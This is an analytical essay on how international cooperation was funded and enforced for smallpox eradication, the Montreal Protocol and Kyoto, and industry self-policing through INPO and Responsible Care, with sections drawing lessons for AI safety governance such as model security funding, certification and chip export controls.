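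Endemic countries paid two-thirds of the total, but most of that was not new money. In *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a review of 118 publications on the campaign, Cohen (2019) quotes Henderson's view that these countries spent little more than they had already been spending to control the disease. Barrett therefore counts only the international money, which he rounds to $100 million, as the extra cost of eradication.

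### What the United States stood to gain

Smallpox cost the United States about $150 million in 1968, although nobody there was catching it. Vaccinations accounted for $93 million, lost work for $42 million, and checks on travellers and delays to ships for most of the rest. The vaccine also killed nine Americans that year.

Barrett treats the $150 million as a permanent annual saving. At a discount rate of 3%, its present value is $5 billion ($150 million ÷ 0.03), or 50 times the international cost. He estimates the saving for the whole world at $1.35 billion a year, and its present value at 450 times the international cost.

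These ratios overstate the return because they ignore the decade or so between the spending and the savings. But the conclusion holds under much harsher assumptions. If the United States had paid the entire $298 million in 1967, including the endemic countries' share, and saved nothing until 1980, it would still have got back about $11 for every dollar. The world figure is less certain because most of it is lost production in poor countries, which Fenner and colleagues extrapolated from a study of India that valued each death at about $825. A higher value for a life would make the benefit much larger.

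At $150 million a year, the United States takes about 61 days to recover the $25 million it contributed. The official history and the Center for Global Development both repeat an incorrect estimate of 26 days.

The United States had so much to gain from eradicating smallpox that it should have made the world a privileged group, in which one member pays for the shared good alone. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, Barrett (2007) observes that free riding should not have threatened the campaign in theory, but in practice "it very nearly failed".

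### How close the programme came to running out of money

In January 1975 Henderson warned the WHO's director-general that the organisation faced an awkward question because it was asking donors for an extra $3.3 million while cutting its own smallpox allocations by 29%. Of the $3.3 million, $2.1 million had arrived. That July, staff estimated that they would need $1.56 million for 1976 on top of the regular budget, and they had $345,000. The shortfall of about $1.2 million was equal to what smallpox cost the United States every three days.

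By February 1976 the only known cases were in Ethiopia. Henderson wrote that the money for Ethiopia would run out in April or May, and that Bangladesh, where staff still had to watch for new cases, had enough only until the end of March. He had expected donors to give generously so close to success, but they did not.

Sweden did much to keep the Asian campaigns going, giving more than $9 million for India between 1974 and 1976 and joining Norway and Denmark in giving more than $5 million for Bangladesh. In Ethiopia the United States provided most of the outside money, including nearly $2 million for helicopters. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* records that programme staff had to appeal personally, often several times, for every contribution.

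Even offices within the WHO put their own budgets first. When the South-East Asia office declined to use its smallpox money in 1967, Henderson arranged for some of it to go to the Americas, where Brazil needed it. Later, when Brazil was free of smallpox and India was struggling, the office for the Americas refused to send money in return.

### Why the United States did not pay for everything

Barrett suggests two reasons. First, American officials may have hoped that others would contribute, and thought it fair that countries sharing the benefit should share the cost. This resembles the game of chicken between two rich countries that would each pay rather than go without. Waiting was a reasonable gamble if the Soviet Union and Sweden might pay instead, and they did. Second, the savings were spread thinly, at about 75 cents a year for each American, so nobody lobbied hard for eradication,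 though nobody opposed it.

Doubt about whether eradication was possible also discouraged donors. *Polio health economics* notes that the WHO began trying to eradicate malaria in 1955 and gave up in 1969, largely for lack of money. UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, was so disappointed that it refused to support another eradication campaign. Cohen recounts that the WHO's director-general reportedly wanted an American in charge of the smallpox campaign so that Americans would take the blame when it failed.

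Doubt alone would not have justified holding back, though. If the United States had paid the whole $98 million, it would have broken even at about a 3% chance of success, even if the savings began only in 1980. Officials could not have made this calculation in 1966, because the study behind the $150 million figure appeared in 1973, but they could have made it by the time of the 1975 shortages. Fenner and colleagues offer a more ordinary explanation for holding back, which is that governments plan in blocks of three to five years and that people who never fall ill don't know whom to thank, unlike patients, who thank whoever treats them.

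### Bringing in countries with other priorities

Most poor countries had good reason to want smallpox gone. Barrett estimates that India's extra cost of elimination was about $17 million and that its annual gains were similar to America's. India had tried to eliminate the disease on its own and failed because it lacked technical and managerial skill, so outside help could succeed without changing what India wanted.

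Other governments were harder to persuade. Ethiopia was busy with malaria and had "absolutely no interest" in smallpox, according to one account that Cohen quotes. Several African countries had mainly a mild form of the disease, little worse than chickenpox. Eliminating it would benefit other countries more than them, which could create a prisoner's dilemma.

Modest payments and personal connections overcame most of this reluctance. In western and central Africa, governments paid their staff's salaries, the WHO paid for petrol and vehicle repairs, and the United States provided nearly everything else. An Austrian physician who was close to Ethiopia's emperor secured the country's agreement. In India, the industrialist J. R. D. Tata persuaded the prime minister to keep supporting the programme. His company also supplied staff and transport, which helped free southern Bihar of smallpox in six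 months.

Some villagers had no choice about being vaccinated. Stanley Music, an epidemiologist who worked in Bangladesh, recalled that vaccinators broke down locked doors and chased people who ran away. The programme's accounts do not include what these people suffered. Using force on them is hard to justify, even though the programme saved so many lives.

### Why polio has taken so much longer

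In 1988 the WHO's member states resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. Cases of wild polio have since fallen by more than 99%, but the virus is still endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan. *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed* (Memish and Ahmed, 2026) reports 42 cases in Afghanistan so far in 2026, up from 21 in all of 2025, and seven in Pakistan, down from 31.

Much of the difference is biological:

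| | Smallpox | Polio |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible signs** | Distinctive rash in those who spread it | Paralysis in fewer than 1% of infected people |
| **Vaccination** | One dose protects for years | At least three doses of the oral vaccine |
| **Storage** | Withstands heat | Needs refrigeration |

Ring vaccination depends on finding infected people quickly, but by the time polio paralyses one child, hundreds of others may be carrying the virus unnoticed. Teams therefore have to vaccinate whole regions repeatedly, which is much harder in a war or where parents distrust them. The weakened live virus in the oral vaccine can also spread among unvaccinated children and regain its ability to paralyse. Arab News' *Ending polio still possible as funding cut by 30 percent* (2025) gives 149 such cases for 2025 at the time of writing, compared with 36 caused by the wild virus. To eradicate polio, countries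 will therefore have to fund vaccination and then stop using the live vaccine together once the wild virus has gone.

Fundraising for polio eradication has been better than it was for smallpox. Rotary International and other private donors have paid part of the cost and lobbied governments to pay more. But the programme still cancelled or postponed activities in 2003 for lack of money, and its 2026 budget is 30% lower after the United States and other governments cut foreign aid. TRT World's *WHO warns US cuts may delay polio eradication* puts the missing American funding for 2025 at $133 million. Barrett estimated in 2004 that the United States would save about $230 million a year if eradication allowed it to stop vaccinating. Ake (2026) reports in *World Polio Day* that extra vaccination rounds in the Democratic Republic of the Congo have no funding.

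Biology probably explains more of the delay in eradicating polio than money does. The polio programme's funding gap up to 2029 is $1.7 billion, while the entire smallpox campaign cost about $1.2–1.9 billion, using Cohen's inflation adjustment. Smallpox workers succeeded on a small and unreliable budget because cases were visible and one vaccine dose was enough. But a disease that is hard to eradicate also creates financial problems, since every missed deadline adds years of costs and tests donors' patience. *Challenges to global measles eradication* argues that polio's overruns have made donors reluctant to take on measles, which is biologically closer to smallpox.

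### What smallpox can teach about AI safety

Smallpox eradication shows that a large beneficiary may pay for the least able participant out of self-interest. Similarly, a government or a leading AI developer could gain by paying to protect the worst-defended company's models from theft, even if nobody else contributed. The American record on smallpox suggests that such a funder might still pay late and only in part, so it would help to have people whose job is to ask for money, as Henderson's staff did.

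Such payments work best when the recipient wants the same result and lacks only the means, as India did. Donors to the smallpox campaign also had an effective vaccine and a way to check that the disease was gone. AI companies know many ways to improve their security, but nobody has a proven method for making a superhuman system safe, so there is nothing comparable to a vaccine to distribute yet.

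The comparison fails most clearly when safety requires an AI developer to hold back a model. No country profited from spreading smallpox, so Ethiopia gave up little when it agreed to take part. A developer that holds back a model gives up revenue and perhaps its lead. Paying for that restraint would mean replacing the lost profit, which could cost far more than better security, and the offer might tempt other companies to threaten to build dangerous models to get paid. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund is a closer precedent because it helped poorer countries give up chemicals that their industries made and used for profit.

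## The Montreal Protocol and the makers of ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies once sold for use in refrigerators, aerosol cans, insulating foam and electronics cleaning. They were cheap and non-toxic, but they destroy stratospheric ozone, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet radiation. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever someone releases it, so each country benefits when others cut back. Protecting the ozone layer is a summation good, because the damage depends on the total released. Unlike eradicating smallpox, protecting the ozone layer required companies to stop selling a product.

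### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

American consumers soon began to avoid CFC sprays. The consumer goods company Johnson Wax gave up CFC propellants in 1975, and other companies followed. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978, but most European governments did not. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) estimates that American producers lost about 20% of the global market as a result.

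Interest faded in the early 1980s, when the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to 2–4%. In 1985, British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Nobody had predicted this, and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs were the cause. Even so, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Aircraft measurements published soon afterwards linked the Antarctic loss to chlorine.

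The original Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). Members later agreed to a complete phase-out, which *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* dates to 1995 for developed countries and 2010 for the world.

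### Why the United States had reason to act alone

In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. If the United States made the same cuts alone, it would still gain about $1.4 trillion, or $65 for every dollar spent. These figures depend heavily on how one values preventing deaths in the distant future, but even if the benefits were 50 times smaller, those of acting alone would have exceeded the cost.

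The United States therefore made the world a privileged group, as it had with smallpox. The country still wanted a treaty, because other countries' cuts would bring it another $2.2 trillion at no extra cost. Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, uses this kind of comparison to explain why the United States accepted the ozone treaty and rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

*Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* objects that national policy does not always follow total costs and benefits. The American record on smallpox, where nobody lobbied hard, supports the objection. On ozone, by contrast, the world's largest CFC producer eventually lobbied for the treaty.

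### DuPont's change of position

In the mid-1970s the American company DuPont had more than half of US CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, but argued that the government should wait two or three years for the results. *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, quotes the company's 1979 statement that "No ozone depletion has ever been detected". That was probably accurate, but CFCs last for decades, so anyone who waits for measurable damage will stop too late.

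In 1980 the EPA proposed wider controls, and DuPont helped organise an industry alliance to resist them. DuPont's chemists had already identified several substitutes, but all were too toxic or too expensive. As the pressure for regulation eased, the company stopped funding research into substitutes.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every assumption they tried. That September, DuPont publicly supported an international limit. It went on to support the treaty but still denied that the science justified immediate cuts, a position its chairman, Richard Heckert, repeated to three senators on 4 March 1988. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

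### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont later told Congress that it had responded to "the rapid advances in the science". That explanation fits March 1988, when the company reversed its position within three weeks, but it is less convincing for 1986. A forecast of 16% ozone loss had not changed DuPont's position around 1980, and in 1986 nobody had yet shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. Still, the company's own calculations that summer did point towards a limit.

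Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise expected profit as the explanation. The main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5–10 times as much, and expected only a few large companies to be able to make them. Customers wouldn't pay such prices while CFCs were available, so the new market depended on government limits. A DuPont manager quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* described chemicals as a business that makes money "at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". But substitutes were also more expensive in 1980, when DuPont was fighting controls, so profit alone can't explain the timing.

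By 1986 the threat of regulation had grown. EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating, and the environmental manager of DuPont's CFC division believed the United States would impose strict rules unless the industry acted decisively to prevent them. DuPont had seen from the aerosol ban what happens when only one country restricts its producers. It preferred a treaty with a slower timetable, and its support depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would give European producers no advantage.

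Fear of lawsuits probably mattered less, because someone with skin cancer could hardly prove that CFCs had caused it, let alone which company had made them. But DuPont had publicly promised to stop making CFCs if the evidence became strong enough, and continuing after March 1988 would have looked bad in court and in the newspapers.

DuPont seems to have acted mainly because it expected strict American rules if it did nothing, and wanted its rivals to face limits too. The prospect of selling substitutes made limits much easier to accept. European producers followed reluctantly. At first they suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough, and would accept only a limit that left room for growth. By 1988 a DuPont vice-president was urging his colleagues to announce the phase-out before a competitor did, so that DuPont would get most of the credit.

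DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning instead of buying its new solvents. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted some substitutes that also harmed ozone.

### How the treaty changed countries' incentives

The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of CFC consumption in 1986 had ratified it. A government could therefore ratify without fear that the treaty would bind it but not its main competitors. The European Community and seven of its members ratified on 16 December 1988, and the treaty took effect two weeks later.

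Members also had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year, and later imports of products containing them, such as refrigerators. From 1993, a member that exported CFCs to a non-member had to count them as its own consumption. These rules gave countries an economic reason to join. They also reduced leakage, the movement of production to countries without limits. Leakage would have cancelled part of the treaty's benefit and put complying companies at a disadvantage. Non-members could be exempted from the import bans if they showed that they met the treaty's limits, so the bans targeted free riders rather than all non-members.

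Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person could delay each cut by ten years, as long as they stayed below that level. This made it cheaper to join, but neither China nor India signed in 1987. The two countries had about 1.9 billion people, so even within the limit they could together have used some 570,000 tonnes a year, roughly half the world's consumption in 1986.

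The members closed this gap in 1990 by creating the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the costs of compliance in poorer ones. These rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007 (Barrett, 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). The money was a selective incentive, because only members could receive it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The treaty also made it hard for a member to block later cuts. If the members couldn't agree on a tighter schedule for chemicals already covered, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of consumption could impose it on every member. By 1998 the members had adjusted or amended the treaty seven times.

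### Whether trade restrictions turned free riding into an assurance game

Barrett argues that the trade restrictions changed the kind of game countries were playing. As a simplified example of how this could work, suppose that 101 identical countries each gain $1 million a year from trade with each of the others. A country's own cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals cost it $20 million a year more than they are worth to it, so without trade restrictions every country would free-ride. Now suppose that treaty members trade only with members, and outsiders only with outsiders. The table leaves out the benefit of other countries' cuts, which a country gets whether or not it joins.

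| Other countries that have joined | Net gain from joining ($ million) | Net gain from staying out ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 70 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 90 | 70 | 10 |

A country is better off joining only if more than 60 others have joined, so the tipping point is 60. This is an assurance game, and a treaty that takes effect only above the tipping point removes the risk of joining too early. But trade can't solve every free-rider problem. If protection cost each country more than $100 million, a country would be better off staying out even when all the others had joined.

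Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, also tested such links between trade and the public good in the laboratory. When a single player could impose the link, groups tried it more often but were less likely to cooperate successfully. They did better overall when the link required a majority large enough to pass the tipping point.

Barrett's main evidence from the treaty itself is that nearly every country joined and the members never had to impose the trade restrictions. By itself this is weak evidence that the restrictions worked, since the same would have happened if countries had wanted to join anyway. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) offers a better test, using ratification dates to estimate whether some countries' decisions sped up or delayed others'. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an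 earlier version as showing that, because of the trade restrictions, early members caused other countries to join.

Other explanations don't require an assurance game. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points to a harm that was easy to explain, scientific agreement, reasonable substitutes, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. Barrett himself accepts that the starting conditions were unusually favourable, but he adds that the problem looks easy only in hindsight. The history of the substitutes supports him. They had no commercial prospects in 1980. Frieherr reported at the time, in *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?*, that large companies and start-ups raced to develop them after the treaty.

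The trade restrictions probably mattered little to the United States, which had enough reason to act without them. They would have mattered more to smaller countries that gained less from their own cuts and depended on imports. China and India joined only after rich countries also offered money, which suggests that the threat of restrictions alone was not enough for countries with large markets of their own.

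### Recovery and the CFC-11 breach

The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment found that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the controlled substances. It projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to NASA and NOAA, although its size also varies with the weather.

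The most serious known breach involved CFC-11, used mainly to make insulating foam. Reported production had ended by 2010, so the amount in the air should have fallen steadily. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, and suspected new production in eastern Asia.

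Two other groups helped to find the source. When investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning organisation, posed as buyers, Chinese foam companies said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes of the annual increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. China inspected factories and closed illegal plants. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, more than reversing the rise.

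The rest of the increase could have come from places with no monitoring station nearby. Even so, scientists detected the cheating by measuring the air, without the cooperation of any factory or government. The protocol's members never used trade sanctions. China had accepted money from the Multilateral Fund to close its CFC plants, which gave its government a reputation to protect.

### Why the Kyoto Protocol worked less well

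The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required industrial countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions by about 5% on average during 2008–12. It set no limits for developing countries and had no trade restrictions. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, but it could demand a generous target for that period or refuse to take part. The United States never ratified the treaty, and in 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30% above its target.

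Better design might not have been enough. Magraw (2008), replying to Sunstein, stresses that far more activities cause climate change than ozone loss. Maxwell and Briscoe add that the costs of cutting CFCs were spread thinly over many users, while the costs of cutting greenhouse gases would fall heavily on a few industries.

Kyoto also shows how paying for restraint can go wrong. Factories that made a common refrigerant released HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as a by-product. Under Kyoto they could earn credits for destroying it. The credits were worth almost twice as much as the refrigerant, which gave the factories a reason to produce more. Barrett cites an estimate that rich countries could have solved the problem for less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion. The Multilateral Fund avoids much of this danger because it pays the costs of compliance rather than the market price of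 each tonne avoided.

### The ozone treaty as a model for AI

Blomquist and colleagues draw their lessons for AI safety from climate change, nuclear safety and global health. A 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues is closer to the ozone treaty, although they modelled it on bodies for aviation, shipping and finance. An international organisation would certify countries that regulate AI properly. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell specialised chips to those countries.

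The import ban could be hard to enforce. Members of the Montreal Protocol considered a similar ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, and abandoned it because experts found it impracticable. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for CFCs but can't tell whether an uncertified AI model helped to design it. Controls on chips are more practical because chips are physical goods, but the controls would have little effect on a country that makes its own chips or believes that winning the AI race is worth more than the trade it would lose. The second situation is the case in the 101-country example where protection costs more than $100 million.

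Another difficulty is that a dangerous AI model may have no adequate substitute. DuPont could replace one refrigerant with another, and its customers mainly wanted refrigeration. An AI company that gives up its most capable model can sell a weaker or more specialised one, but customers may want the abilities that make the stronger model dangerous. The analogy works better where safety is an added cost. A developer that is better at safety than its rivals could gain from rules that require them to match it, as DuPont hoped to gain from the CFC limits. Voluntary accords between AI companies cannot secure this advantage, because a rival can ignore them.

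The small number of producers looks like a more promising parallel, since fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated the CFC business and only a few developers build the most advanced AI. But CFC substitutes were harder to make than CFCs, which kept the number of producers small. In AI, the cost of building a model of a given ability tends to fall, so more organisations will later be able to build today's most dangerous models. Someone could also steal a copy of a finished model instead of building one.

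CFCs also leave evidence in the air, whereas a secret training run leaves nothing comparable, so inspectors would need access to data centres or reliable records of where chips are. Several years of illegal CFC-11 production delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, because the damage depends on the total released. But if a single AI system could cause a catastrophe, inspectors would have to find it before anyone used it.

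## Industry self-policing in nuclear power and chemicals

Two American industries tried to police themselves after disasters. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the utilities that owned nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and five years later the main American chemical association adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care. INPO is widely regarded as a success, but the best-known study of Responsible Care found that its members cut their pollution no faster than other companies.

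### Why one accident threatened every nuclear plant

After Three Mile Island, public opposition and tighter regulation hurt the whole American nuclear industry, including utilities that had done nothing wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) describes similar reactions elsewhere. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, and the 1986 Chernobyl accident strengthened anti-nuclear movements in Germany and Switzerland. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), a political scientist's book on INPO, takes its title from this shared danger and describes how the utilities came to see that each depended on the worst performer among them.

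A shared reputation is a public good for the companies in an industry, so each is tempted to free-ride. Suppose an accident anywhere would cost each of 50 utilities $1 billion, and one utility can spend $3 million on a precaution that lowers the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $50 million to the industry but only $1 million to that utility, so the utility will not pay for it unless the others reward or pressure it to do so.

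The utilities were also liable for one another's accidents. Under a 1975 amendment to the Price-Anderson Act, which governs nuclear liability, every operator must help pay if damages from an accident at any plant exceed the owner's insurance. The bloggers Devanney and Reddy both cite this rule as a reason the utilities created INPO, although the utilities created no such body in the four years the rule was in force before Three Mile Island. Trout suggests that the rule had little effect because operators paid only after an accident, and that they acted once they had experienced one and begun paying insurance premiums in advance.

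Companies that share a reputation can also protect it by hiding problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge. According to Trout, other plant owners pressed the two sides to settle, and they did.

### How INPO works

INPO sends teams to each plant to watch people work, examine equipment and interview managers. The teams include staff from other utilities. In early 2026, INPO had 300 employees and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Its first chief executive was a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, which had an excellent safety record. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* attributes much of INPO's effectiveness to its separate dealings with workers, managers and senior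 executives, which make it hard for a plant manager to keep bad news from executives.

After each visit, INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the utilities' chief executives when they meet, so an executive whose plant is rated poorly has to face colleagues who know that the plant endangers them too. In the laboratory experiments described earlier, players could punish free riders only because they saw what each had contributed. INPO's ratings give utilities similar information about each other, and it comes from inspectors instead of the utility being rated.

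Insurance adds a selective incentive. Utilities jointly own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which insures their plants against damage. NEIL insures only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to set premiums.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, backs both with its power to fine a utility or close a plant. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, as saying that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The NRC also relies on INPO to oversee some training programmes.

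Much of what INPO recommends also saves its members money. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. If each of INPO's 360 staff costs $300,000 a year, the total is $108 million, which the industry recovers by avoiding 11 shutdowns. Utilities also pay for the improvements INPO asks for, which surely cost far more than its staff, but the plant that makes an improvement gets part of the benefit.

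### Peach Bottom

Peer pressure failed for years at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant operated by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a January 1988 letter to the utility's board. The utility's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

INPO's inspectors reported declining performance in December 1984. A year later they found standards "unacceptably low" and gave the plant a rating of 5. Pate warned the chief executive in person and in writing, and INPO scheduled its inspections earlier than usual. In October 1986 it improved the plant's rating to 4.

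Five months later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had not discovered this. Six contract engineers from General Electric, whom the utility had hired to make the operators more professional, reported it to management first and went to the NRC when nothing changed. People the utility interviewed alleged that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time, and that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights.

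The shutdown did not solve the problem either, and in September 1987 INPO again gave the plant a 5. Pate concluded that the utility was blaming its operators for a culture that came "from the top down", and that moving the same managers into new positions would change little. He asked the utility to send his letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's leaders. Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a local watchdog group. The NRC later proposed a record $1.25 million fine for the utility and smaller fines for 33 operators, as the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reported. The agency allowed the plant to restart in 1989, after its staff decided that the changes had reached the "root causes", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

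Trout, apparently referring to this case, writes that INPO once got a utility's two top executives dismissed by leaking damning information to the NRC. INPO seems to have been less secretive than that, since Pate asked the utility itself to pass the letter to the NRC. The request still seriously threatened the executives, because the NRC would decide whether the plant could reopen.

INPO had correctly identified the problem more than two years before the shutdown, but it could not make the executives act while the plant was earning money. The insurer, NEIL, had been receiving INPO's evaluations since 1984, yet Pate's chronology mentions no action by NEIL. The NRC had also criticised the plant's management in 1986 but did not close the plant then. Peer pressure seems to have removed the executives only after the regulator had stopped the plant from earning money. At other plants, a poor rating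 may have been enough to prompt changes, but those cases attract less attention because no crisis followed.

### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors have improved greatly since INPO began. In 1980 they produced a little over half their maximum possible output, and by 2000 close to 90%. A typical reactor went from several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year to fewer than one. Rees's study, based on well over one hundred interviews, describes appalling safety practices before Three Mile Island and treats INPO as a powerful cause of the change. According to Camacho, modelling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998 found that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

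The absence of another major accident is weaker evidence. Three Mile Island happened after roughly 500 reactor-years of American commercial operation, and more than 4,000 have passed since. If the original accident rate was one in 500 reactor-years and plants became no safer, the chance of going 4,000 without another accident would be about 0.03%. If the original rate was only one in 5,000 and the industry was unlucky in 1979, that chance would be about 45%.

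INPO's effect is also hard to separate from that of other changes. The NRC tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained decades of experience. Every utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison. INPO probably deserves much of the credit, because its inspections cover matters the NRC does not, but nobody can say how much it would have achieved without the NRC.

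Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture as one reason for plans to reduce NRC inspections. If utilities heed INPO partly because they fear the NRC, fewer inspections could also reduce INPO's influence.

### Responsible Care

Like the nuclear utilities, chemical companies shared a reputation. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted the Responsible Care code and required every member to take part. Nash, who has studied such codes, observes that trade associations impose them only in industries that the public distrusts or considers dangerous.

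The programme had ten principles and six codes, which covered more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to adopt these practices but set no targets for results. One code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper or by redesigning its factories.

Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody from outside had to check the report. The association said it would expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had expelled none for doing so. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". As early as 1994, *Policing Pollution*, a study for Australia's Criminology Research Council, pointed to the programme's collective action problems.

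### What King and Lenox measured

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of Responsible Care reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. The study used these reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were members of Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were larger than average and owned about a third of the factories.

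King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity because a pound of one can be far more dangerous than a pound of another. They based the weights on the smallest spill of each chemical that companies must report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.

They then estimated how much a factory of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release each year, and measured how far each factory was above or below that figure. By this measure, a factory can cut its pollution and still fall further behind. Suppose the normal figure falls from 100 to 80 while one factory's releases fall from 130 to 120. The factory has cut its releases by about 8%, but it has gone from 30 above normal to 40 above.

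Companies that were large, well known or made mainly chemicals were more likely to be members, as one would expect of those with the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members also polluted more than comparable non-members. The industry improved faster after 1990 than before, and its toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the decade. But members improved no faster than they had before the programme, and their relative performance improved more slowly than that of non-members.

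King and Lenox are cautious about the last result. When they compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically reliable, but only the few companies that joined or left after 1990 could affect this comparison. Members may also have reported their pollution more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were and leave them with fewer easy improvements than the figures suggest. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not make members improve faster than non-members.

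### Why members did no better

King and Lenox attribute the result to two kinds of opportunism. Poor performers may join a programme to hide among better companies, and any company may reduce its efforts once membership protects it from criticism, since after an accident it can say that it was following accepted practice. Both are possible only while outsiders cannot tell which members are doing the required work.

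The evidence better fits the second explanation, that members relaxed their efforts. The association was more than a century old when it adopted Responsible Care, so most of the 1990 members cannot have joined to hide behind the programme, though some may have stayed for that reason. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirtier companies rushed to join later or that cleaner ones left. Relaxed effort would explain why members failed to speed up when the rest of the industry did. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have done more to improve non-members' performance, by drawing campaigners' and regulators' attention to them.

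The good that chemical companies shared was also their industry's reputation rather than clean air. Pollution hurts a chemical company mainly when the public notices it, whereas a fishing village that overfishes goes hungry. An industry association can therefore serve its members by changing public opinion without reducing pollution.

Later comparisons support this interpretation. Researchers matched members' factories with similar factories owned by non-members. Between 1988 and 2001, toxic pollution from the members' factories rose by about 16% relative to the others, a worse result than King and Lenox had found, but members had roughly two-thirds fewer accidents. These results are compatible if companies worked hardest to prevent the failures that make the news. An explosion damages the whole industry's reputation within hours, while few people notice when a factory is slow to cut its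 routine emissions.

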